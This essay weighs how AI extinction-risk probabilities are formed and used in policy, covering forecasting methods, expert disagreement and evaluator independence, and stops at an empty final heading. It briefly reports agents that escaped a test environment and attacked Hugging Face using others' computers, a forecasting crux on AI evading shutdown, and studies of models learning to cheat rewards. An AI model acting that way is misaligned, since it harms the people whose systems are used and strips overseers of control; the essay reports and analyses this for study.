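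When two people both give a p(doom) of 10%, one may mean the chance that everyone dies by 2100, and the other the chance that people ever lose control of their future. A reader of an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that AI risk also lacks a baseline. Astronomers can state the chance that an asteroid will hit us if nobody tries to deflect it, but AI exists only if people build it, and companies already try to make it controllable so that they can sell it. A p(doom) therefore includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent doom.

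### Three ways to justify a number

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that there are three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability, and that none of them works for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in October 2026, when p(doom) was attracting more attention from policymakers than ever.

Induction means counting how often similar things have happened. Insurers have records of millions of accidents, and their estimates might differ by 20% depending on which records they use. For AI, people have suggested looking at animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the people AI has already killed doesn't help either because, as titotal points out in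 *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, there have been too few deaths to establish a trend, and the trend would describe today's systems rather than the ones people fear.

Deduction means calculating the probability from a reliable theory. This partly works for asteroids. We have seen thousands of small impacts, so astronomers can work out how often large ones should occur, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Brain-based estimates, such as Cotra's, concern when someone could train a powerful system, not whether people could control it.

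That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter at 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons, they found speculation much like anyone else's.

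We could still trust a forecaster who had a good enough record, but they argue that no record could show skill at judging very unlikely events. Suppose that Fay always states the true probability, and that Gus does too, except that he never goes below 1%. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Gus's average Brier score is then worse by only

0.01³ / 3 ≈ 0.0000003,

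because he is wrong on one question in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. Luck affects the scores so much more than this that we would need about a trillion questions to be confident that Fay was better.

This result depends on mixing unlikely events with ordinary ones. If we asked Gus about 300 independent events that he rates at 1% each, and none of them happened, we would have reason to doubt him, because there would be only a 5% chance of that if his ratings were right. So we can catch someone who greatly exaggerates rare risks in general. But a person who is good at judging the risk of bank failures and burst dams may still be bad at judging the risk from AI, and we couldn't find that out by asking more questions about banks and dams.

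### Refusing to give a number

Governments have to decide what to do about AI whether or not anyone can justify a probability. Suppose that a law would cost $100 billion and reduce the chance of an AI disaster by a tenth, and that the disaster would do $100 trillion of damage, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. If p is the chance of the disaster without the law, the law is worth its cost when

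p × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $100 billion,

which means when p is above 1%. A minister who accepts the other figures but rejects the law because nobody knows p is acting as if p were below 1%.

An estimate given in words instead of numbers is still a guess. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, who oversaw the report, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had agreed on the wording without noticing how much their estimates differed. Numbers can mislead too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

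Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to governments restricting freedom because of forecasts that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to people forecasting extinction. Their concern is a good reason to demand evidence, but it doesn't settle what to do when the evidence is poor, since doing nothing can also expose people to a danger they never accepted. Another reader pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is also a forecast about an event without precedent, so if all such forecasts are unreliable, they have little reason to be confident in it.

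### Choosing a reference class

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a course on decision-making for Israeli schools. The members took an inside view, looking at their own plans and progress, and expected to finish in about two years. One of them then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

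The outside view worked well there because it was clear which teams were similar. Usually there are several possible reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor quote an example from the forecasting researcher Tetlock. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have looked at failed negotiations, at countries leaving international agreements, or at forced changes of currency.

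The choice of reference class can decide the forecast for AI. If we class AI as a new technology, we should expect it to transform society over decades and leave humanity in charge, as steam power and electricity did. If we class it as a new and cleverer species, the precedents are much worse. Most kinds of large mammal in Australia and the Americas died out after people arrived, though a changing climate may have contributed. If we class the warnings about AI with earlier predictions of the end of the world, we should expect them to be wrong, because all those predictions failed.

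The record of failed prophecies of human extinction is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one. Warnings of smaller disasters are a fairer comparison, and some of them were right, such as epidemiologists' warnings of a pandemic in the years before COVID. The comparison with other species also depends on which cases we pick, since Africa, where large mammals had evolved alongside humans, lost far fewer of them.

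Averaging the three classes would make little sense, because adding a fourth would change the answer. It is better to ask what caused the outcome in each class and whether AI shares that cause. Humans stayed in charge after the invention of steam engines because the engines couldn't plan, and large mammals died out partly because people wanted meat and land. Asking about causes means taking an inside view, so the outside view can't replace a theory of how AI will behave.

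### Seventy years without AGI

Sometimes all we know is that something has not happened yet. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. If we begin by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, then after n failures and no successes, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is

m / (n + m + 1).

AI became a field of research at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then counts as one failed attempt to build AGI, n is 70, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

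But in 1956, when n was 0, the same rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI by 1966. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on "semi-informative priors", Tom Davidson tried to correct this with a lower starting probability, about 1 in 300 for the first year, which he chose by comparing AGI with other ambitious research goals. After 70 years without AGI, this gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the next ten years.

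Years are also an odd unit for counting attempts, because the field did far more research in 2025 than in 1960, so Davidson also counted by the amount of research or computing power. The table shows how much the choice of unit can change the result. The first, third and fourth rows use Laplace's rule, and the growth figures in the last two rows are assumptions.

| What counts as one attempt | Attempts so far | Attempts in the next ten years | Chance of AGI in that time |
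|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| A year, starting from 1 in 300 | 70 | 10 | 2.6% |
| A tenfold increase in the computing power used for the largest training run | 20 | 5 | 19% |
| A small, fixed amount of research | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

Davidson defined AGI as programs that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. To estimate when it might arrive, he imagined someone who had gone into isolation when AI research began, and who each year learned only how much research and computing the field had used and that AGI had not arrived. After weighing several methods of this kind, he gave AGI about an 8% chance of arriving by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. The person in isolation wouldn't know that AI can now write software and prove theorems, which is the best evidence we have about how close AGI is. The method is still useful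 as a starting point, and as an answer to anyone who thinks the chance is one in a million. But it only estimates when AGI might arrive, and doesn't address how likely AGI is to be a disaster.

### Reading the history of technology

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that many disagreements about AI are really about history. It covers the debate over whether AI will transform society, leaving aside whether the result would be good or bad. According to the paper, people disagree about three things that technical knowledge can't settle: whether something non-biological can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology, and whether progress will speed up, stay steady or stall.

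Their best example is a long argument between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil had used. Kurzweil believed that technology as a whole grows exponentially, because each invention makes the next one easier. Modis believed that all growth eventually levels off. The early part of a curve that levels off looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so the data could not show who was right.

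Both kinds of curve have misled forecasters. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth in coal output, predicted that progress would become a "straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72% of the population, but about 92% of Americans now use it.

Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that none of the three questions has a scientific answer. Whether AI speeds up its own development depends on the returns to research, which companies could measure much better than they do now. The argument also doesn't depend on whether a machine is "really" intelligent, as long as it can do the work. But Fisher and Severini are right that knowing how to build a language model doesn't make someone an authority on how technologies have changed societies.

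*But AI is Different*, an essay in the newsletter AI Policy Takes, criticises people who fear AI for dismissing every historical precedent on the grounds that a superintelligence would be too powerful for it to apply. No observation of present systems can refute this reply, and the essay attributes much of the disagreement between well-informed people to it. A commenter that described itself as an AI agent answered that sceptics have the same problem, since they have to assume that AI is similar enough to their chosen precedent. The commenter is right, and both sides have to explain which similarities matter.

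### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where we know the odds (as in roulette), from uncertainty, where we don't. Analysts now speak of deep uncertainty when experts can't agree on the odds or even on which model to use to estimate them.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg showed that most people treat known and unknown odds differently. In his example, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because they would have to think that red and black each had less than a 50% chance.

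One response is to use imprecise probabilities, which replace a single number with a range. Someone might say that the chance of an AI disaster is between 0.1% and 20%. The $100 billion law above was worth its cost if the chance exceeded 1%, so this range doesn't show whether the law is worth passing. A measure that reduced the risk just as much for $1 billion would be worth its cost if the chance exceeded 0.01%, which is true throughout the range.

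Giving a range is more honest, but someone still has to justify both ends, the 0.1% and the 20%. A range wide enough to be safe may also be too wide to guide a decision. A cautious government might plan for the worst figure in the range, but then whoever proposes the most extreme figure controls the decision.

An average can also hide how wide the range is. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. He puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 1.6%, but prefers to show the whole spread of possible values. Suppose someone considers three models of AI risk equally plausible, and the models give probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The middle value is 1%, but the average is about 7%. Bates's warning applies here, since none of the models gives a probability near 7%. Yet anyone calculating the expected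 harm has to use the average, because most of the danger comes from the possibility that the third model is correct.

### Pascal's mugging

When the stakes are high enough, even a tiny probability can dominate a decision. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that we should believe in God if there is any chance that he exists, because the reward would be infinite. Yudkowsky described a version without infinities in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. In it, a stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people in another universe unless you give him five dollars.

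Suppose you give his story a probability of 1 in 10²⁰ and he threatens 10³⁰ people. Multiplying the two gives 10 billion expected deaths, so apparently you should pay. If you lower your probability, he can threaten more people. Adding zeros takes him no effort, and the number grows faster than his story loses believability.

Robin Hanson replied that the probability should fall as the number of people at stake rises. If there are 10³⁰ people, very few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others, so you are unlikely to be one of those few. Some philosophers instead limit how much any outcome can matter, or ignore probabilities below some threshold. The problem with a threshold is that anyone can divide a large risk into pieces that each fall below it. For example, a factory could poison a river by releasing a thousand doses, each with a risk small enough to ignore.

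Arguments for reducing the risk of extinction sometimes resemble Pascal's mugging. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. Reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average, and raising it by the same amount would lose as many. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody could tell which of the two a research grant or a new law had done.

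Most prominent warnings about AI don't need Pascal's reasoning, though Narayanan and Kapoor think it strongly influences people who work on AI safety. People who put the risk at 10% aren't relying on a tiny probability, and Yudkowsky, who thinks disaster is likely, rejects arguments that do. But a made-up 1% can dominate a decision as easily as a made-up 1 in 10²⁰, because 1% of eight billion lives is 80 million. The mugger's threat is easy to dismiss because we have no more reason to think that paying him would save people than that it would kill them. A warning about AI deserves more attention if it comes with evidence that the danger is real and that a particular measure would reduce it.

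### Twenty-two people argue for eight weeks

If the two sides disagree because they haven't understood each other, a long and careful discussion should bring their probabilities closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants.

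The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or annual world output below a trillion dollars for at least a million years. Participants read background material, debated in an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

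| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being | 30% | 40% |
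| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force that determines the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The debate seems to have changed forecasts even less than the first two rows suggest. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between their forecasts.

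The two groups agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century but disagreed about what it would do. In effect, they had chosen different reference classes. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and thought killing everyone would be very hard. The concerned participants started from what had happened to other species when humans arrived, and were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

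The researchers chose 22 people because they disagreed, so the medians don't represent experts in general. But the lack of agreement is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars in many fields who had worked with their intellectual opponents. Only about 34% said either side had changed its beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated.

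### Questions that could settle part of it by 2030

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. A good crux needs conditional forecasts, meaning the probability of catastrophe if the answer turns out to be yes and the probability if it turns out to be no. These have to be consistent with the person's present view. For example, someone at 25% might think that a question has a 20% chance of a yes, which would lower their p(doom) to 6.2%, while a no would raise it to 29.7%:

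0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

The same rule limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their mind. Someone who puts the probability at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that they will ever raise it to 1%, since a higher chance would already put their estimate above 0.1%.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, while its absence would reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without those abilities appearing. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

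Many other questions mattered to only one side. The sceptics cared most about new lethal technologies and about AI that harmed people in pursuit of power, while the concerned group cared most about progress in making AI safe. AI's near-term effect on the economy and its progress at many specific skills hardly mattered to either group, although people argue about them constantly. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds.

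People can also interpret the same early indicator differently. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 left their test environment and used another company's computers. Someone who already feared AI could see this as the first part of the METR crux coming true. A sceptic could reply that the attack doesn't show whether such agents could keep copies of themselves running while people tried to shut them down. Forecasters can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by agreeing in advance exactly what would count.

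Conditional forecasts could also help governments choose between policies. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials who hear that an event has a 20% chance of happening learn little about whether they could change that chance. They recommend asking how the forecast would differ under different policies. The answers have to be interpreted carefully, though, because a conditional probability doesn't measure cause and effect. Suppose governments would sign a strict AI treaty only after a frightening accident. Catastrophe could then be more probable given a treaty than without one, even if the treaty made everyone safer, because treaties would exist mostly in worlds where AI had turned out to be dangerous. To estimate the treaty's effect, a forecaster has to compare worlds with and without the treaty that had the same accident.

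### Bets and markets on extinction

Bets can show whether people believe what they say, but someone who bets on extinction and wins can't collect. In 2017 Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by having Caplan pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030.

The bet is effectively a 13-year loan, so the p(doom) we infer from it depends on the interest rate Yudkowsky could have got elsewhere. If he could have borrowed at 2% above inflation, he would have owed $129 by 2030. Under the bet he owes $200 if the world survives, so the bet is a better deal only if he thinks the chance of doom is above 35%, which brings his expected repayment below $129. At 5% above inflation, a chance of 6% is enough. A small error in our estimate of his borrowing rate therefore makes a large difference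 to the p(doom) we infer.

Prediction markets have the same problem. A contract that pays a dollar if humanity dies out is worth nothing to its owner even if extinction is likely. A contract that pays a dollar if humanity survives until 2100 does better, but at 3% interest, a dollar in 2100 is worth only about 11 cents today. A 5% chance of extinction would lower the price by about half a cent, which is less than many traders would pay in fees. Sarma and colleagues add that people dislike tying up their money for decades, and that a rich trader can easily move the price when few others are trading.

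Reciprocal scoring, another way to score long-term forecasts, rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. On questions about COVID policy, it worked as well as ordinary scoring. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it gives accurate results only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth. Where there is little evidence to find, the best way to win may be to repeat the median from the last tournament.

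### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Governments can't wait for a reliable p(doom), because some of the evidence they would need might arrive only with the disaster. Whether to wait for evidence of a particular harm depends on what could happen in the meantime. If AI starts to eliminate jobs, a government can see this in employment figures and still have time to pay for retraining. If an AI copies itself onto computers around the world, it may be too late to start writing rules for shutting it down. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues suggest that policy on jobs can respond to economic effects that have already appeared, while safety measures should respond to what AI systems are able to do.

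They also compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which military planners prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. A government could prepare for rapid AI progress in the same way, and rethink its plans if AI began to do more than half of AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. One of their readers replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Several measures seem to pass both tests, so governments could adopt them without choosing between estimates of 0.12% and 20%. Fixing weaknesses in the software that runs hospitals and power grids would protect them from ordinary criminals as well as from AI. Requiring companies to report serious incidents would help whether the next one involved a stolen database or another attack by runaway agents. Hiring officials who understand AI would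 help a government write good rules and reject bad ones.

A long halt to AI development is harder to justify in this way. It would be very expensive if the danger were small, and if only some countries took part, less careful developers elsewhere might overtake those that stopped. Agreeing on p(doom) wouldn't settle the matter, since two people who both say 10% can disagree about whether a halt would lower the risk. People with very different probabilities can also agree that the risk is too high. Several sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study found their own low figures worrying, and one wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance.

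Governments have sometimes acted on incomplete evidence and corrected the policy later. In September 1987, they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, while scientists were still working out what had caused the hole over Antarctica. The first version required only modest cuts, along with regular scientific reviews. As the evidence became stronger, governments tightened the limits and eventually banned most of the chemicals. A first law on AI could likewise begin with testing and reporting, and set out which results would lead to stricter rules and which would allow governments to relax them.

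## How forecasting communities can mislead themselves and others

A government that acts before the evidence is conclusive depends heavily on the people who gather and interpret it. Many of the people who do this for AI know one another, read the same blogs, and have worked for the same few companies and charities. Even if they are all honest and careful, they could still give the public a distorted picture because of who joins the field, whom they listen to and whom they depend on.

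### Who becomes an expert

People who find the core argument convincing are more likely to work on AI risk. Suppose that 1,000 people read about the argument and it convinces 100 of them. If half of those 100 go into the field, but only 2% of the other 900 do, the field will contain 50 believers and 18 doubters. A survey would find that 74% of the experts accept the argument, although it convinced only 10% of the people who read about it.

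Surveys of AI researchers in general have a milder version of this problem, because people choose whether to reply. About 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey replied. If worried researchers made up 20% of the profession but were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up 33% of the respondents. Nobody knows whether worried researchers were more or less likely to reply.

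Every field selects for people who are interested in its subject. We still trust glaciologists about ice because their measurements would expose a shared mistake. Selection is more likely to mislead a field when measurements are scarce, as they are for superintelligence. It also deprives believers of careful rebuttals they need to see, because people who think the argument is silly usually stop reading early and never write one.

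One remedy is to pay people who did not choose the question to study it. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its superforecasters, and they hardly changed their minds, so familiarity with the argument is evidently not enough to make people accept it.

### Twelve opinions, two judgements

Suppose that Ines and Omar each study whether AGI will arrive by 2035, without talking to each other. Each of them says yes 70% of the time when the true answer is yes, and 30% of the time when it is no. If both say yes, a reader who started at 50% should multiply the odds by 7/3 twice:

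(7/3)² ≈ 5.4, which gives a probability of 84%.

Ten friends then adopt the same view because they trust Ines and Omar. A journalist who interviews all twelve finds complete agreement. A reader who takes them for twelve independent judges will multiply the odds by 7/3 twelve times:

(7/3)¹² ≈ 26,000, which gives a probability of 99.996%.

But the ten friends would have repeated whatever Ines and Omar had concluded, so they add nothing, and the right answer is still 84%.

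Copying distorts averages too. If Ines says 10% and Omar says 40%, the average is 25%. If two of the friends then copy Ines and eight copy Omar, the average of all twelve forecasts rises to 32.5% only because Omar is more popular.

People can easily make this mistake with public statements that have many signatures. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI. Within two weeks, as Fisher and Severini recount, UN secretary-general António Guterres responded by telling the world to take seriously what "scientists and experts" had declared. The signatories did not have to say what had persuaded them, so readers can't tell from the list how many of them reached that view independently.

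The alarm of November 2026 has a similar structure. Mother Jones quotes three frightened people: Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board. Cotra and Christiano are married, and METR began as a team at a research centre that Christiano ran. The magazine says METR's study of Anthropic is the most influential new evidence behind the general rise in alarm. All three people are well informed, and each may have other reasons for fear, but a reader shouldn't count their fears as three independent pieces of evidence.

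Deferring to someone better informed is often sensible, since nobody has time to check everything, but it does harm when people report borrowed beliefs as their own findings. Forecasters can avoid this by reporting both the estimate they reached before hearing anyone else's and the one they would bet on after considering other people's views. Averages should include only the first estimate.

### Evaluators and the companies they study

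Outsiders learn much of what they know about unreleased AI from evaluators to whom the companies give access, above all METR. METR refuses donations even from employees of the leading AI companies, but it uses those companies' models heavily for free. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) points out that METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

In 2026 METR disclosed some closer ties. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of the study of Anthropic received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw from the work. None of its employees owned Anthropic shares at the time, but METR acknowledged that some "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies." *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a further disclosure that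 METR shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence test that the law applies to accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

Such ties can matter even when nobody lies. An evaluator who will need a company's permission again next year, or who might want a job there, has a reason to choose gentle wording. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has written that she and many other researchers have felt unable to share criticism of AI companies beyond a few trusted people. She blames confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power.

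A company can also have formal power over what its reviewers publish. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had the right to remove sensitive material and even veto publication. Zvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that when Anthropic cut the November study, METR could only tell readers how much access it had received, that material was missing, and whether its findings depended on that material.

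The February review is nevertheless good evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults:

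- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which covered every probability below 50%.
- The question stood in a table about abilities that Anthropic did "not expect to see" soon, which may have nudged people towards saying no.
- Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question.

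Rechecking only the unwelcome answers biases a survey even if every check is honest, because mistakes in the other direction go uncorrected. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests. Anthropic allowed METR's review to be published in full.

Ties to donors can also bias an evaluator towards alarm. METR raised about $71 million in six months of 2026, partly from donors who worry about AI catastrophe and are unlikely to mind a frightening result. Pressure from companies and pressure from donors may partly cancel out, but nobody has measured either.

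Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the complaint to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR. He finds the same names and funders across many of them. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, has advised OpenAI, worked for a charity whose funds also support METR, and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's tournaments supply much of the evidence about how well people predict AI, so these ties are a good reason to check its work. But the institute published the superforecasters' low estimates of the risk, which it probably would not have done if its funders' worries had shaped its results.

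### Who profits, and who counts as an expert

AI companies can profit from the belief that their products are powerful, even dangerously so. ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. News that its models are improving twice as fast could attract investors as well as worry regulators. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused some chief executives of warning about AI because regulation would protect them from new competitors. But he invests in AI companies, so he gains if governments ignore the warnings. Critics have interests too, since a writer who became well known for calling AI overhyped has something to lose by admitting that it works.

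In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists rarely ask where frightening claims about AI come from. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned of disaster, his former colleague Evan Hubinger supported him by putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told a BBC interviewer that this figure was "not unreasonable", and she replied, "Wow." Ball thinks the industry has spent years teaching people to respond like that. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to Ball, people in the industry get a respectful hearing whether they predict paradise or extinction, while critics are ignored or treated as token sceptics.

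Ball and Bender are right that building AI doesn't qualify someone to predict what it will do to civilisation. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton attributes the disagreement between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and has said that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". His Nobel prize doesn't make an estimate that comes from his mood more reliable. Researchers at Anthropic have used models that the public hasn't seen, so they are good witnesses on whether AI speeds up AI research, but they have no special knowledge of how armies or parliaments would respond.

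None of this shows whether 10% is too high. A tobacco company has an obvious motive to deny that smoking causes cancer, but we know it is wrong from studies of smokers' lungs. Singal, who says he donates to effective altruism and knows people in the field, replies similarly to critics who dwell on the rationalists' unusual private lives. He also mocks the idea that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, is a neutral voice of calm, since few people would lose more from a public panic about AI.

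Singal quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who thinks some AI executives talk about the end of the world because rationalists have always talked that way, not because of anything they have seen in their laboratories. If he is right, their warnings are not evidence, since the executives would have issued them whatever they saw. Newport's charge doesn't refute the argument behind the warnings, and it applies less to people who were surprised by the evidence. METR's report surprised its own team, so it is more informative than another warning from someone who had predicted a speed-up for years.

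### Claims that nothing could count against

The rules of probability don't allow anyone to treat both AI's misbehaviour and its good behaviour as signs of danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that present training methods produce dangerous goals. If they do, the chance of a serious incident this year is 60%, and if they don't, it is 20%. After an incident, the 50% should rise to 75%:

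(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%.

After a year without one, it should fall to 33%:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 33%.

Anyone who became more worried after the attack on Hugging Face therefore has to accept that a year without such incidents would have been reassuring. They can argue that it would have been only slightly reassuring, because a clever system would hide its aims. But then such years are likely whether or not AI systems have dangerous aims, and anyone confident of the danger needs other evidence for it.

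Dismissive writers can make claims that are just as hard to refute. An essay in Persuasion argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, and that comparing machines with people is a "fool's errand". On that view, no achievement could show that a machine had become more intelligent than us. But it would be equally meaningless to say that machines will remain less intelligent, so this point can't reassure anyone. The essay also argues that runaway self-improvement is impossible because virtually all processes reach an equilibrium. That is probably true, but without saying where the equilibrium lies, the essay doesn't rule out any finite level of intelligence.

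### Forecasts that change the future

Forecasts about AI can change what they predict, because they reach the people who build it. Some of the earliest warnings about AI helped start companies that now worry the people who gave those warnings. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through an event run by Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Elon Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 and co-founded OpenAI the next year, partly because he feared what Google might do with AI. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman was teasing a critic, and somebody would probably have built large language models anyway, but the warnings seem to have brought money and talent to AGI before it was commercially attractive.

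Talk of a race can work the same way. A company that thinks the first superintelligence will decide everything has a strong reason to hurry, and its haste makes its rivals hurry too. Fisher and Severini note that Vinge made competition part of his case in 1993, arguing that people would stop at nothing to be first. The race may also be imaginary at first. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States built more of its own. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful.

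Warnings might even affect AI systems, if language models imitate what they read about rogue AI. In 2025 Nathan Hu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, trained a model on invented documents that discussed AI cheating its reward system without demonstrating how. The model became more likely to cheat, though further standard training removed the worst of this behaviour.

Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models from scratch on ordinary text plus varying amounts of extra material about AI. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in test questions, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. The models were small by current standards, and choosing an answer in a test is very different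 from attacking a company. Still, the result supports the hypothesis, and it suggests that developers would do better to add examples of well-behaved AI than to ask people worried about AI to stop writing about it.

A warning can also lead people to prevent the predicted harm, which can make the forecaster look foolish. In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong in January 2000. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been imaginary. Countries that spent much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that a lot of the money was wasted. Forecasters can guard against this ambiguity by stating both what they expect to happen and what they would expect if nobody acted.

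### Groups at the community's edge

A few people have come to serious harm in groups that grew out of the rationalist community. Ozy Brennan, who belongs to the community, investigated several of these groups for the magazine *Asterisk* in 2025. The most notorious, known as the Zizians, has links to six violent deaths. Other groups hurt nobody physically but left former members with lasting psychological damage.

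Brennan looks for causes in both how these groups lived and what they believed. The community attracts people who hope that better thinking will let them save the world, and some of them look for a leader who claims to know how. In the worst groups, members lived and worked together, lost touch with outsiders, spent long hours analysing one another's minds, and acted on conclusions that most people would have taken as a sign of faulty reasoning. The belief that humanity's survival was at stake made it easier to justify extreme demands.

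This reporting covers a handful of small groups and relies largely on what people remembered afterwards. It can't show whether rationalists form such groups more often than members of churches, political movements or meditation centres do, because nobody has counted. It also has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, just as the violence of an animal-rights group has no bearing on whether animals suffer. But it counts against the idea that studying biases protects people from being badly misled, and so against deferring to someone merely because they have studied biases.

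### Absurdity, moving goalposts and late proof

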